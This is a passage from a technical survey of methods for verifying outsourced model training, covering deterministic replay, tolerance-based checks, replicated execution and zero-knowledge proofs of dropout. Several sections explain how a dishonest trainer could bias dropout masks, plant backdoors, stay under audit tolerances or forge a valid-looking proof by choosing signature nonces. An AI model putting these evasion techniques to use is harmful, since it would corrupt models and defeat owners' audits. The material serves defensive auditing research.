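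| Job | GPU | Extra time compared with PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100 | 312% |
| Training Llama-1B (about 1 billion weights) | T4 | 374% |
| Training Llama-1B | A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B with LoRA | A100 | 126% |

The last figure is the most relevant to owners who fine-tune. If two trainers each take 2.26 times as long as an ordinary run, together they use about 4.5 times as much computing.

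Even that is optimistic, because Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU, and most developers now train in 16 bits or fewer, which is much faster. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, later compared a newer version with well-optimised 16-bit PyTorch on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. RepOps was 12.2 times slower when it used 16-bit numbers, and 6.8 times slower when it used 8-bit integers for most of the matrix multiplications. The 8-bit version was only 5.2 times slower on six such machines, where PyTorch spends more time on communication.

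Donaghy and colleagues accepted this drawback to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and compare the result with a published hash. Besides fixing the order of additions within each GPU, they had to fix the order in which the 48 GPUs combined their results, and define the data stream so that it didn't depend on how many GPUs read it. They also had to make every device treat very small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do so. Hashing the full state at every step added about 6 seconds, roughly a fifth of the time per step.

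The run had to restart several times, and the repeated steps gave the same hashes, which is good evidence that the system works on the original cluster. But OPEN-1B used no dropout, so the run didn't test whether dropout masks match across devices. RepOps is proprietary, so an outside auditor may have to run it without being able to check it for faults.

### Cheaper ways to get the same bits

Rhyner and colleagues point out that a fixed order of addition isn't always enough to reproduce the same bits, because AMD and NVIDIA hardware rounds intermediate results differently at low precision. Their system, CertiSum, avoids rounding inside the sums. In the 4-bit format they use, every number is a small integer multiplied by a shared power of two, so each product is a whole number of a common unit. A 32-bit floating-point total can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million. If the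 absolute values of the products, measured in that unit, add up to less than that, no partial sum needs rounding and every order gives the same result.

CertiSum checks this condition with upper bounds that take little compute, and recomputes the remaining sums exactly. On web text, 99.2% of the matrix results met the condition, but CertiSum sends attention and almost all the weight updates directly to slower exact code, which handles about half the arithmetic or more. Training took 12% to 61% longer than inexact 4-bit training with large inputs, and up to 77% longer with small ones. In 200-step runs, the AMD and NVIDIA machines produced identical weights and optimizer states. The overhead is much lower than OPEN-1B's, but CertiSum requires recent GPUs that support the format, and the runs were short.

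Badash and colleagues simulated the trainer's GPU on an ordinary processor, without changing the trainer's program. To find the order in which the GPU adds numbers, they gave it huge numbers that cancel out, together with tiny ones. The tiny numbers show up in the sum only if the GPU adds the huge ones to each other first. They ran further tests to find out how it rounds. Their simulator exactly reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices for several NVIDIA designs. It covers only matrix multiplication, and an ordinary processor is far too slow to replay a large job, so it seems most useful to a judge or referee who has to recompute one disputed operation.

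| Method | Where the result can be replayed | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode in NVIDIA's Megatron Core | Same type and arrangement of GPUs | 2% |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Three types of NVIDIA GPU tested | 20–40%, probably plus the cost of 64-bit arithmetic |
| RepOps, 8-bit (Donaghy and colleagues) | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 420–580% |
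| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with 4-bit support | 12–77% |
| Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues) | Ordinary processors, matrix multiplication only | None for the trainer |

The first row, from Rhyner and colleagues' survey of earlier systems, is the closest to everyday practice. Developers of large models increasingly want repeatable runs for their own purposes. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system behind DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end, and AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* page documents a deterministic mode in its Primus training software for debugging and regression tests. Replay across different hardware is much less common. In *Verde Verification System In Production*, Gensyn describes using Verde and RepOps for training and fine-tuning, whereas CertiSum and Hawkeye are research systems.

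Avoiding the hardware problem is therefore the sensible choice for most owners. If the contract already names the hardware and software versions, it only needs to add a requirement for deterministic mode, and the auditor can rent the same set-up. A short trial replay before the main job would show whether the hashes match.

### What a match proves

Matching hashes prove that the declared code, data, starting weights and seed produce the delivered weights. If the code generates the dropout masks by the agreed formula, the trainer can't have biased them in any way that affected the model. The same goes for the order of the data, the initial weights and the augmentation. Any data the trainer secretly added would also change the hash.

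The hashes can match even if the seed was chosen unfairly or the declared code or data is harmful. Whether the seed is chosen fairly has to be settled before training. If the declared dropout function drops every unit for images of apples, the replay will do the same and the hashes will match. The auditor therefore has to read the code and use independent copies of both the dropout function and the random number generator.

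Checking the data is harder. An auditor of OPEN-1B can be certain which documents went into the steps they replayed, but the collection has 332 million documents, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their claim that an audit makes it certain which biases may be present in a model therefore seems too strong.

The auditor also needs access to everything used in the training, including the data and the model weights. An owner with medical records or licensed text may not be allowed to share them with another company. If the trainer fine-tunes its own secret model, only auditors it trusts with the weights can do the replay, which limits the owner's choice of auditor.

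A full replay on the same hardware costs about as much as the original run, which the owner may have outsourced because it couldn't afford the machines. Replaying a small fine-tuning job may cost a few dollars and be well worth it. For OPEN-1B, one H100 working at an eighth of the speed of an eight-GPU machine would need about 2.4 years to replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues ask many volunteers to check individual steps. An auditor who can't obtain suitable hardware, or whose trainer never switched on deterministic mode, can't expect the hashes to match and has to decide how large a difference rounding alone could explain.

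## Replaying the training with a tolerance for rounding error

An auditor can replay a stretch of training from one of the trainer's saved checkpoints and measure how far the result is from the trainer's next checkpoint. If the gap is smaller than an agreed *tolerance*, the auditor attributes it to rounding and accepts the stretch. The auditor can use whatever GPU is available, and the trainer needs no deterministic mode, rounding log or special library. However, a dishonest trainer can change the training slightly and still pass.

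### Choosing the tolerance

A *false rejection* is an honest stretch that the auditor rejects, and a *false acceptance* is a tampered stretch that the auditor accepts. Suppose that honest stretches of some job end 10 units from the trainer's checkpoint on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and tampered stretches end 18 units away, with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a normal distribution, the auditor has these options:

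| Tolerance | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 25.2% |

The chance of a false rejection also grows with the number of stretches checked. An auditor who uses a tolerance of 14 and checks 50 honest stretches has a 68% chance of rejecting at least one of them. With a tolerance of 16, the chance is about 7%, but a quarter of the tampered stretches now pass.

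The auditor can measure the false rejection rate in advance by replaying honest training on several machines. The false acceptance rate is much harder to measure because it depends on the attack, and a trainer who knows the tolerance can keep deviations just below it. Replaying shorter stretches of training makes both errors rarer, since rounding differences have less time to grow, but it requires more checkpoints.

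### Proof-of-Learning and its weaknesses

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this kind of replay for two purposes: settling disputes over who trained a model, and checking work done by outside machines. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the numbers of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The auditor picks the largest weight updates in each epoch, reruns the k steps behind each one, and compares the weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) reduces the definition of a valid log to one condition, which has to hold for every entry:

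distance(next saved weights, weights obtained by replaying from the current entry) ≤ ε

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues chose the tolerance by comparing rounding error with the distance between two models trained independently, from different starting weights and with different batch orders. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Replaying all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the same batches, gave 95.5%, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one would be. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced this to 57%. The auditor therefore has to compare weights at intermediate checkpoints, though one checkpoint per epoch kept the error well below that of a full replay. Srivastava and colleagues later got exact matches between the original and replayed training.

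The original paper argued that faking such a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang and colleagues contradicted this in 2022 with fake logs that passed and took less work to produce. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included all seven original authors, agreed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that the method was insecure. They found that Zhang and colleagues' attacks either couldn't be reproduced or needed a loose tolerance, which an auditor could avoid by requiring more frequent checkpoints. But they also developed new attacks that worked across different settings and took a fraction as much work.

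Fang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the tolerance. Nobody has a precise model of how rounding errors affect training, so nobody can prove which tolerance best separates honest steps from false ones. Selecting the largest updates is also a weakness, because a dishonest trainer can influence which steps the auditor checks. They conclude that a provably secure version will require a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

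In most of these attacks, someone seeks credit for training that never took place. A trainer who biases the dropout masks does train the model, and only has to keep the altered steps within the tolerance. The analysis in *Proof-of-Learning* assumes fixed dropout masks, but the published log format has no entry for them. An owner who uses this format should add the agreed seed and the formula for generating the masks from it.

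### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, compare gradients, and set the limits by measuring how much honest runs differ on different hardware. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The owner publishes the starting model, the data, the settings, the seeds, the batch order and the length of the intervals between checkpoints.
2. Someone the owner trusts trains honestly for a few intervals and replays them on several types of GPU. For each trainable weight, they record the largest difference between the original and replayed gradients, both as an absolute number and relative to the size of the gradient.
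3. They sort the differences, read off 23 percentiles and multiply each by a safety factor of 3. If the 90th percentile is 2 millionths, the limit at that percentile is 6 millionths.
4. The trainer does the job, saves the weights and the optimizer's state at the end of each interval, and commits to all the checkpoints.
5. Several auditors replay an interval from its first checkpoint. Each then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the auditor's final weights and one at the trainer's. The interval passes if most of the auditors find that the differences are within the limits at every percentile, on both measures.

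The reason for using gradients is that some directions in weight space matter more than others. If H is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, then for a small gap between two sets of weights,

difference in gradients ≈ H × difference in weights.

Suppose the trainer's weights are 0.001 away from the auditor's. The gradients differ by 0.1 if that gap lies in a direction where H multiplies by 100, but by only 0.00001 if it lies in a direction where H multiplies by 0.01. The distance between the weights is the same in both cases. Percentiles also help because a single overall distance can hide a large change in a small group of weights.

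This makes the test more sensitive to changes that affect the loss on the batch used for the comparison, and less sensitive to all others. For example, the batch probably doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so the test would be less sensitive to the backdoor. Su and colleagues acknowledge the general problem by claiming only to detect deviations visible in the gradients.

Comparing only a random sample of the gradient's entries speeds up the check. For a layer with 24.9 million weights, a sample of 200,000 reduced the time to calculate the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds and gave almost the same limits. But the sample covers only 0.8% of the entries, so it would miss a change confined to 100 weights about 45% of the time.

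### How often the gradient limits were wrong

Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one type of AMD GPU. They used two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). Even without the safety factor, limits set from the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps on either measure.

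An owner would like to calibrate once and reuse the limits for later jobs. Su and colleagues tested this with the safety factor and found an average false rejection rate of 0.055%, with a maximum of 1.1%. There were 17 false rejections in 31 tests of 1,000 intervals each, and 11 occurred in one test that applied limits calibrated on mathematics problems to general instructions. All 31 tests used Qwen3-4B, one-step intervals, and at most three types of GPU for the replay. They also used plain gradient descent without momentum, whereas most fine-tuning jobs use optimizers that keep running averages.

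Even a false-rejection rate of 1.1% per interval would be too high for an audit that fails the trainer after one bad interval. In one set-up that Su and colleagues recommend, the auditors replay 25 intervals of 2,000 steps each. If each interval had an independent 1.1% chance of a false rejection, 24% of honest trainers would fail. At the average rate of 0.055%, 1.4% would fail, still more than the 0.5% that Su and colleagues assume for a whole audit. An owner should therefore calibrate the limits on the job's own data and let the trainer ask for a second replay on other hardware.

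In tests of four kinds of attack, the auditors rejected every attacked interval and no honest ones. The trainer left out a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, computed at lower precision than agreed, or altered the input data. With intervals of one step, the gradient differences were typically between 700 and 2.4 million times the limit.

Su and colleagues also tested a trainer who knows the limits and steers the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as possible without exceeding them. For each model, they picked the 100 examples it classified correctly by the narrowest margins and counted how many answers the attack changed. For comparison, they repeated the test with a limit on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning.

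| Model | Weight distance, checkpoint at every step | Weight distance, checkpoint every 2,000 steps | Gradient limits, both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 0% |

The zeros mean that the attack, which stayed within the limits and passed the audit, was too weak to change any of the answers. But it lasted only 100 steps, and small changes can add up over a longer run. For Qwen3-4B with a checkpoint at every step, the attack closed about 1/71,000 of the gap between the right and wrong answers for the typical example. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would close about 14% of the gap. This crude extrapolation suggests that the limits leave little room for this attack even in a long job.

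Longer intervals between checkpoints save a lot of storage. For a job with a million steps and 24.9 million trainable weights, saving a checkpoint at every step takes about 100 terabytes, while saving one every 2,000 steps takes 50 gigabytes.

The method doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state, and it assumes that most of the auditors are honest. It doesn't keep the data private from the auditors. Su and colleagues also warn that the limits may become invalid after a substantial change in the model, training settings, software or hardware.

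### Would a substituted dropout mask exceed the limits?

Nobody seems to have tested this. In Su and colleagues' method, the auditor uses the published seeds to determine the masks, but none of their attacks replaces a mask. The answer here is therefore inferred from how much the gradient changes.

The closest attack they tested was leaving out a tenth of the batch. With intervals of one step, it typically produced gradient differences about 1,300 times the limit for ResNet-152 and 180,000 times the limit for Stable Diffusion, with the two language models in between.

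For comparison, a substituted mask changes the gradient of each weight that carries a dropout layer's output to the next layer. Each example in the batch contributes one term to such a weight's gradient, and the mask sets that term to zero with probability r, the dropout rate. If the trainer uses a different random mask with the same rate, each term changes by about √(2r) times its typical size. If the terms from different examples are unrelated and average about zero, the gradient for the whole batch changes by the same proportion. Under the same assumptions, leaving out a tenth of the batch changes the gradient by about a third.

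| Dropout rate | Change in the gradient from a substituted mask | Compared with leaving out a tenth of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 3 times as large |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.3 times as large |
| 0.05 | 32% | About the same |

Replacing the whole mask should therefore produce a difference at least a thousand times the limits when the auditor replays that step alone. A smaller change should also be detectable. Blanking out one image in a batch of 128, at a dropout rate of 0.5, changes the gradient by about 9%. This is roughly a quarter of the effect of leaving out a tenth of the batch, but still hundreds of times the limit.

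The estimate ignores effects on other layers and is much less reliable for long intervals. Rounding differences build up over 2,000 steps, so the limits have to be looser. Su and colleagues report how far the attacks exceeded the limits, but only for single steps. An attack that biases nearly every mask, such as neuron separation, would probably still exceed the looser limits, but one substituted mask among 2,000 might not. An owner can test this with little effort by having someone replace a single mask in a trial run and checking whether the auditor rejects it.

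A tolerance on weight distance could easily be too loose. *Proof-of-Learning* suggests setting it to the average size of a few gradient updates. By the same estimate, a substituted mask at a dropout rate of 0.1 changes an update by at most about 45% of its size, so the substitution would pass. An auditor who compares weights should set the tolerance just above the measured rounding error, which for a single step is far smaller than an update.

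Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, show how loose a calibrated tolerance can become. They replayed 50-step segments of training for networks with up to about 500,000 weights. Each checkpoint included the state of the random augmentation, so that the replay could crop and flip the pictures as the original run did. They measured the error relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance(replayed end, trainer's end) / distance(replayed end, start)

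Nguyen and colleagues normally set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in replays of the auditor's own honest run. The factor of ten makes the check less likely to reject honest trainers, but it also lets some dishonest ones pass. For a small convolutional network whose replays didn't match bit for bit, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and the check still rejected 3% of honest runs. In one test with a tolerance of 0.65, the check accepted a segment in which the trainer had skipped 15 of the 50 steps. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test substituted dropout masks, but replacing all 50 masks at a dropout rate of 0.1 should give an error of at most about 0.45, which would also pass at that tolerance.

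### Why the auditor must use the same seed

If the auditor uses a different seed, the replay's dropout masks differ from the trainer's even if both parties are honest. The gradients then differ by about as much as if a dishonest trainer had substituted a mask. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest trainer would also accept the dishonest one.

Runs that start from different random weights are even harder to compare. Two units in a layer can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing the network's output, so two networks can behave identically but have very different weights. Nguyen and colleagues say that such runs have no single correct result to recompute.

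Their alternative is to compare statistics that should be similar across honest runs. The trainer reports figures for each step, such as the size of the gradient and how far its entries agree in sign, and the auditor compares them with figures from a separate honest run. The comparison detected every run in which the trainer had reversed the sign of 30% or more of the gradient's entries. When the trainer reversed only 10%, it detected none of the runs for two of the three types of network and 29% for the third. It also couldn't identify runs in which the trainer had skipped some of the training and filled the gap with slightly altered statistics from genuine steps. The best detector ranked such a run as more suspicious than an honest one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. As with a mask log, the auditor has to trust the trainer to report these statistics honestly.

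### Giving the same stretch to several providers

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) compare the models' behavior instead of their weights. One provider trains the whole model. At some points during training, the owner also sends the current weights to several other providers, and all of them train for the same number of steps with their own seeds. Honest providers should return models that behave similarly, so a model with a planted backdoor should behave differently from the rest.

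To measure behaviour, they hide parts of some sample images and record how each model's answers change. In the main experiment, 16 providers trained from the same checkpoint, and eight of them each planted a different backdoor. This gives 120 pairs of models, 28 of which contain two honest models. The owner doesn't know which pairs those are, so the program sorts the distances between the models in all 120 pairs and finds the group of 28 distances with the least variation. A statistical test then checks whether a provider's distances to the others fit that group. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers.

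The owner needs very little computing power, but has to know roughly how many providers are honest. The method also requires that the cheaters don't cooperate or use the same backdoor. A corrupted dropout library shared by several providers is therefore a risk here too, since the program might misidentify their similar models as the honest group.

If providers use different dropout masks, their results will differ even after one training step, although Jia, Wyllie and colleagues write that comparing after just one step should remove all variation except small differences due to hardware and software. Different seeds let a trainer hide any manipulation that affects behaviour no more than ordinary randomness does. In Su and colleagues' version of the method, with six honest providers and one dishonest one, a trainer who stayed within this range still changed 64% of the targeted answers. Their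 attack only had to change answers that were already close calls, which affects behaviour much less than planting a backdoor does.

Nobody appears to have tried using replicated execution to detect biased dropout masks. A severe attack that makes the model miss a whole class might stand out, but a milder one could look like ordinary variation. An owner who can hire several providers would do better to give them all the same seed. Honest results would then differ only by rounding error, so the owner could set much tighter limits.

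Each extra provider adds to the cost because it repeats every step the owner chooses to check and needs its own copy of the training data.

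## Proving that the right dropout mask was applied without revealing the data

Replay doesn't work when the auditor isn't allowed to see the training data or the weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* could help. It lets an auditor verify that a program produced a stated result from hidden inputs, and it reveals nothing else about those inputs.

Lee and colleagues built such a proof for dropout. The trainer proves that it computed a mask from a checkable seed and applied the mask to a layer's activations, which stay private. The published version is slow and has gaps that a dishonest trainer could exploit.

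### From a label to a proved mask

For each dropout layer at each training step, the trainer does the following:

1. It writes down the model's name, the step, the batch number, the layer and a *nonce*, a fresh number supplied by the auditor. It hashes all this into a short label.
2. It signs the label with its secret key, using a common digital signature scheme called Ed25519.
3. It hashes the signature. The result is the seed.
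4. It hashes the seed together with a counter (0, 1, 2 and so on). Each hash gives eight 32-bit numbers, and a unit survives if its number is at least r × 2³², where r is the dropout rate.
5. It multiplies the layer's activations by 65,536 and rounds them to whole numbers.
6. It gives the seed, the rate and the rounded activations to a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*. This software runs a program and produces a *receipt*, a proof that the program really gave the output it reports. Here the program generates the mask again and applies it to the rounded activations.

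In the earlier four-unit example, the rate was 0.5, so the cut-off is 2³¹, or about 2.15 billion. If the four numbers are 3.05, 0.94, 0.34 and 3.99 billion, the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1. The activations 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 are encoded as 131,072, 32,768, 65,536 and 196,608. The program doubles the first and last, sets the other two to zero, and returns 262,144, 0, 0 and 393,216, which represent 4.0, 0, 0 and 6.0.

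The receipt makes three items public: a hash of the mask, a hash of the layer's output and the number of entries. The auditor checks that the signature is valid for the label and hashes to the stated seed, that the receipt is valid, and that its public items match what the trainer recorded during training. As described, those items don't include the seed or the dropout rate, so the auditor should also compute the mask from the seed and the agreed rate, and compare its hash with the one in the receipt.

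The first four steps are useful even without the proof because they produce the same mask on every type of processor, which PyTorch's standard generators do not. Lee and colleagues compared a Python version with the virtual machine's version at dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The masks matched, and so did the outputs once both versions followed the same rounding rules. Generating and hashing the masks this way made a forward pass (the calculation of the network's outputs) only modestly slower, so an owner whose auditor is allowed to see the data could use these steps and skip the proof.

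### How long the proofs take

The timing test used tensors (tables of activations) with 128, 512 and 2,048 elements. Lee and colleagues give the times only in plots, on an axis from about 6 to 40 seconds, and don't say what machine they used. The time depended mainly on the number of elements and hardly at all on the dropout rate.

The example layer in the CIFAR-100 job has 524,288 mask entries per step, 256 times as many as the largest tensor in that test. The results in the table are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that the largest tensor took 40 seconds and that the time grows in proportion to the number of entries.

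| Job | Mask entries per step | Proving time per step | Proving time for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, one dropout layer, 7,040 steps | 524,288 | 2.8 hours | 2.3 years |
| Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights, 100 steps | 6.6 billion | 4 years | 400 years |

The second row uses the same assumptions about adapters as the earlier estimate of a mask log's size. The proofs are independent, so a thousand machines could prove every mask in the CIFAR-100 layer in about 20 hours. That would still be far too expensive for training a small image classifier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that speed is the main obstacle and suggest proving only a random sample of layers and steps, designing special circuits for tensor operations, or using faster hardware.

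### More than one valid seed

The scheme relies on the trainer having only one possible seed for each label. A cryptographic tool called a *verifiable random function* can provide this. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues describe it in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* as the public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the output, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The function must also have *uniqueness*, meaning nobody can find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same key and input.

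Lee and colleagues concede that signing a label and hashing the signature is not a standard function of this kind, but they claim that the seed is deterministic. With honest software it is. A dishonest trainer can get around this because of how Ed25519 makes a signature:

R = r·B

S = r + h·s, where h = hash(R, public key, message)

B is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, s is a secret number derived from the signer's key, and r is a number the signer uses only for this message (not the dropout rate). The signature consists of R and S. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, instruct the signer to compute r by hashing the message with another part of the secret key. Software that follows this rule always produces the same signature for the same message. But the auditor doesn't have the secret key and can check only that

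S·B = R + h·A,

where A = s·B is the public key. This equation holds whatever r the signer picked.

A toy version with ordinary numbers shows why. Let B = 1 and s = 7, so A = 7. If r = 20 and the hash happens to be 5, then S = 20 + 5 × 7 = 55, and the auditor confirms that 55 = 20 + 5 × 7. If the signer uses r = 21 instead and the hash happens to be 9, then S = 84, which also passes the check because 84 = 21 + 9 × 7. The two signatures hash to different seeds, which give different masks.

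The trainer can therefore try as many masks as it likes at every step, which gives it far more power than picking one seed for the whole run. Even so, trying masks at random is a weak way to hide images from the network. Suppose the trainer makes 1,000 signatures at each step and uses the mask that drops the most units for a picture of an apple. In the example layer, that mask would drop about 2,152 of the 4,096 units for the picture, or 52.5% instead of 50%. This is far below the rates that did lasting damage in the partial sample dropping attacks. An auditor with all the masks and the labels would also notice the bias, since the total number of drops for apples would be more than 200 standard deviations too high. A trainer who measured how each mask changed the model could probably do more harm, but would need much more computation.

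Replacing the signature with a standard verifiable random function closes this gap. In the elliptic-curve version that Goldberg and colleagues specify,

output = hash(x·H),

where x is the secret key and H is a point computed from the input. (The full formula adds some fixed constants.) The accompanying proof shows that the same x links x·H to the public key. The signer still needs a one-time number to make the proof, but that number doesn't affect the output. A trainer who changes it gets a different proof of the same seed. One variant uses the same curve as Ed25519, so the change should be small.

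Goldberg and colleagues also specify a version that signs the input with RSA, an older signature system, and hashes the signature, as Lee and colleagues do. It works because a correctly generated RSA key allows only one valid signature per message. But a dishonest signer could deliberately generate a faulty key, so the specification forbids this version wherever that is a risk. That includes this setting, because the trainer generates its own key.

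Even with the elliptic-curve version, the trainer could generate many keys and keep the one whose masks it prefers. The owner should therefore have the trainer register its public key before the auditor reveals a long random nonce. The contents and order of each batch also need to be set in advance. The label contains only the batch's number, so a trainer who knows the mask could otherwise rearrange the pictures within the batch.

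An owner who follows the contract described earlier doesn't need a verifiable random function, because the agreed master seed leaves the trainer nothing to choose. The function is useful when the trainer has to keep the seeds secret from outsiders but still prove later that it followed the rules.

### Is the mask secret?

Lee and colleagues write that their proof reveals neither the masks nor other sensitive information about the training. But the trainer sends the auditor the seed, and anyone with the seed and the dropout rate can compute the mask. Leaving out the seed wouldn't help, because the auditor also receives the signature and can hash it to get the seed.

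A standard verifiable random function has the same limitation. Under Goldberg and colleagues' definition, anyone can compute the output from the proof, so it looks random only to people who have neither the secret key nor the proof. To hide a mask from the auditor, the trainer would have to keep the seed and its proof as private inputs and check them inside the virtual machine, which would take even longer.

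This hardly matters for dropout, and an auditor who can compute the masks can also test them for bias. It would matter for privacy noise, which must stay secret.

### Whether the proof describes the real training run

A more serious problem is that the training program and the proof use separate copies of the activations. The program applies dropout in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and passes the result to the next layer. The trainer then rounds the layer's input and passes it to the virtual machine. The published protocol does not force the two calculations to agree.

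A dishonest trainer could train with a biased mask, then produce a valid proof by running the correct mask on the same activations or on a table of zeros. The receipt contains a hash of the output, but the auditor has no independent record of that output to check it against. A mask log written by the trainer has the same weakness, and Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of using a verifiable random function alone. Their proof shows that the correct mask was applied to the activations supplied, but not that training used those activations or the resulting output.

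Their tampering tests don't cover a trainer who proves the wrong calculation, because that trainer doesn't need to edit a finished proof. The tests started from a valid proof and replaced the seed, claimed a different dropout rate, or changed the claimed activations while keeping the old receipt. The checks rejected all three changes, which they report as 100% detection. Signatures and hashes should catch edits like these.

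The proof has to connect the mask to something the owner already holds, and the obvious candidate is the delivered model. A published hash of the real activations wouldn't be enough, because the trainer would write that hash too. If the proof covers every step from the agreed starting weights to the hash of the delivered weights, then the owner's weights are the ones the proved calculation produces, and it doesn't matter what else the trainer ran.

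### Proving whole training steps

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible for a small network. The trainer commits to the dataset and the model, proves each update, and folds each proof into the previous ones. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes, and the auditor can check it in 130 milliseconds, however many steps it covers. But producing it took 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights and batches of 16 pictures. At that speed, the 900,000 pictures in the CIFAR-100 job would take about 19 months, and a standard VGG-16 has 14 times as many weights.

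Low-rank adaptation makes the proof easier because most of the weights are frozen. A system called VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, the backward pass (which works out how to change the weights) and the update for one batch. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this proof takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 steps would take about seven hours to prove.

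Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim much faster proofs, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for 2,048 tokens. The 7-billion-weight fine-tuning job in the table above uses eight times as many tokens per step. If proving time grew in proportion to the tokens, proving the job's 100 steps would take about four to seven hours, compared with six minutes to train. Their system also proves how the trainer selected each batch. The selection rule can be public, so that anyone can replay it, or private, to hide which examples were in the batch. This proof would prevent the data-ordering attacks if the trainer also could not influence the seed.

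These figures need independent confirmation. The work is a preprint, and its introduction and literature review cover Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping, which have little to do with proofs of training. The abstract lists batch selection and weight updates among the things the system proves, but not dropout. An owner should ask for a working demonstration before relying on the system.

Proof systems of this type also check exact whole-number arithmetic, not the arithmetic that GPUs normally perform, so the trainer has to convert the model to fixed-point numbers first. The proof applies to the delivered weights only if the trainer delivers the fixed-point version. Akgül and colleagues report that the conversion and other approximations made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty) by 2% to 3%.

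Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead want to prove the arithmetic the GPU actually performs. Their design, published in June 2026, covers dropout in principle, because the trainer commits in advance to a specification that lists the random operations and a master seed. During training, the trainer publishes hashes of selected intermediate results. If the auditor challenges a step, the trainer runs it again on a GPU and gives the intermediate results to a virtual machine. The virtual machine checks them against the published hashes, then recomputes a random selection of entries, because recomputing all of them would take too long.

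If the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries, the chance of missing a change that affects at least 1% of a tensor is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. Dropout attacks can change less than 1%. Blanking out one image in the example layer changes about 0.4% of the output, since half the entries would have been zero anyway. The auditor would miss this about once in 67 million checks. If the trainer switched off one extra unit for the whole batch, about 64 entries would change, and the auditor would miss it 57% of the time. The auditor would almost certainly catch the neuron separation attack, which reserves about 410 units.

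Developers of such proof systems have no strong reason to leave out dropout, because it should add little to the time needed to produce a proof. That time depends on the number of *constraints*, the equations that the prover has to show are true. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for one multiplication and addition, and about 7,500 for one block of the hash function that Lee and colleagues use. If the layer before the example layer also has 4,096 units, recomputing one activation takes about 369,000 constraints. Generating the random number for its mask entry takes one more hash, which adds 2%. By the same estimates, a hash function designed for such proofs needs only about 50 constraints, which would make the increase negligible.

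Nobody has built this design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. They estimate that the trainer's costs would rise by 2% to 10%, mostly because the GPUs would have to run deterministically. Their first target is the pretraining of very large models, where dropout is rare.

They also write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the standard method for the backward pass, for a model with a million weights or more. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report one for a model with 10 million, and VeriLoRA's results also seem to contradict the claim. The claim may be true if it refers only to proofs of a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic.

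| System | Random operations it covers | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Dropout masks, with the gaps described above | One layer; 2,048 elements in the timing test | Up to about 40 seconds per mask |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | None listed in the abstract | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | None listed in the summary by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 13 billion weights, adapters only | About 250 seconds per step |
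| Akgül and colleagues | Batch selection | Language models, adapters only | 17–31 seconds per step (claimed) |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | All operations listed in the specification | Not built; designed for hundreds of billions of weights | Not measured |

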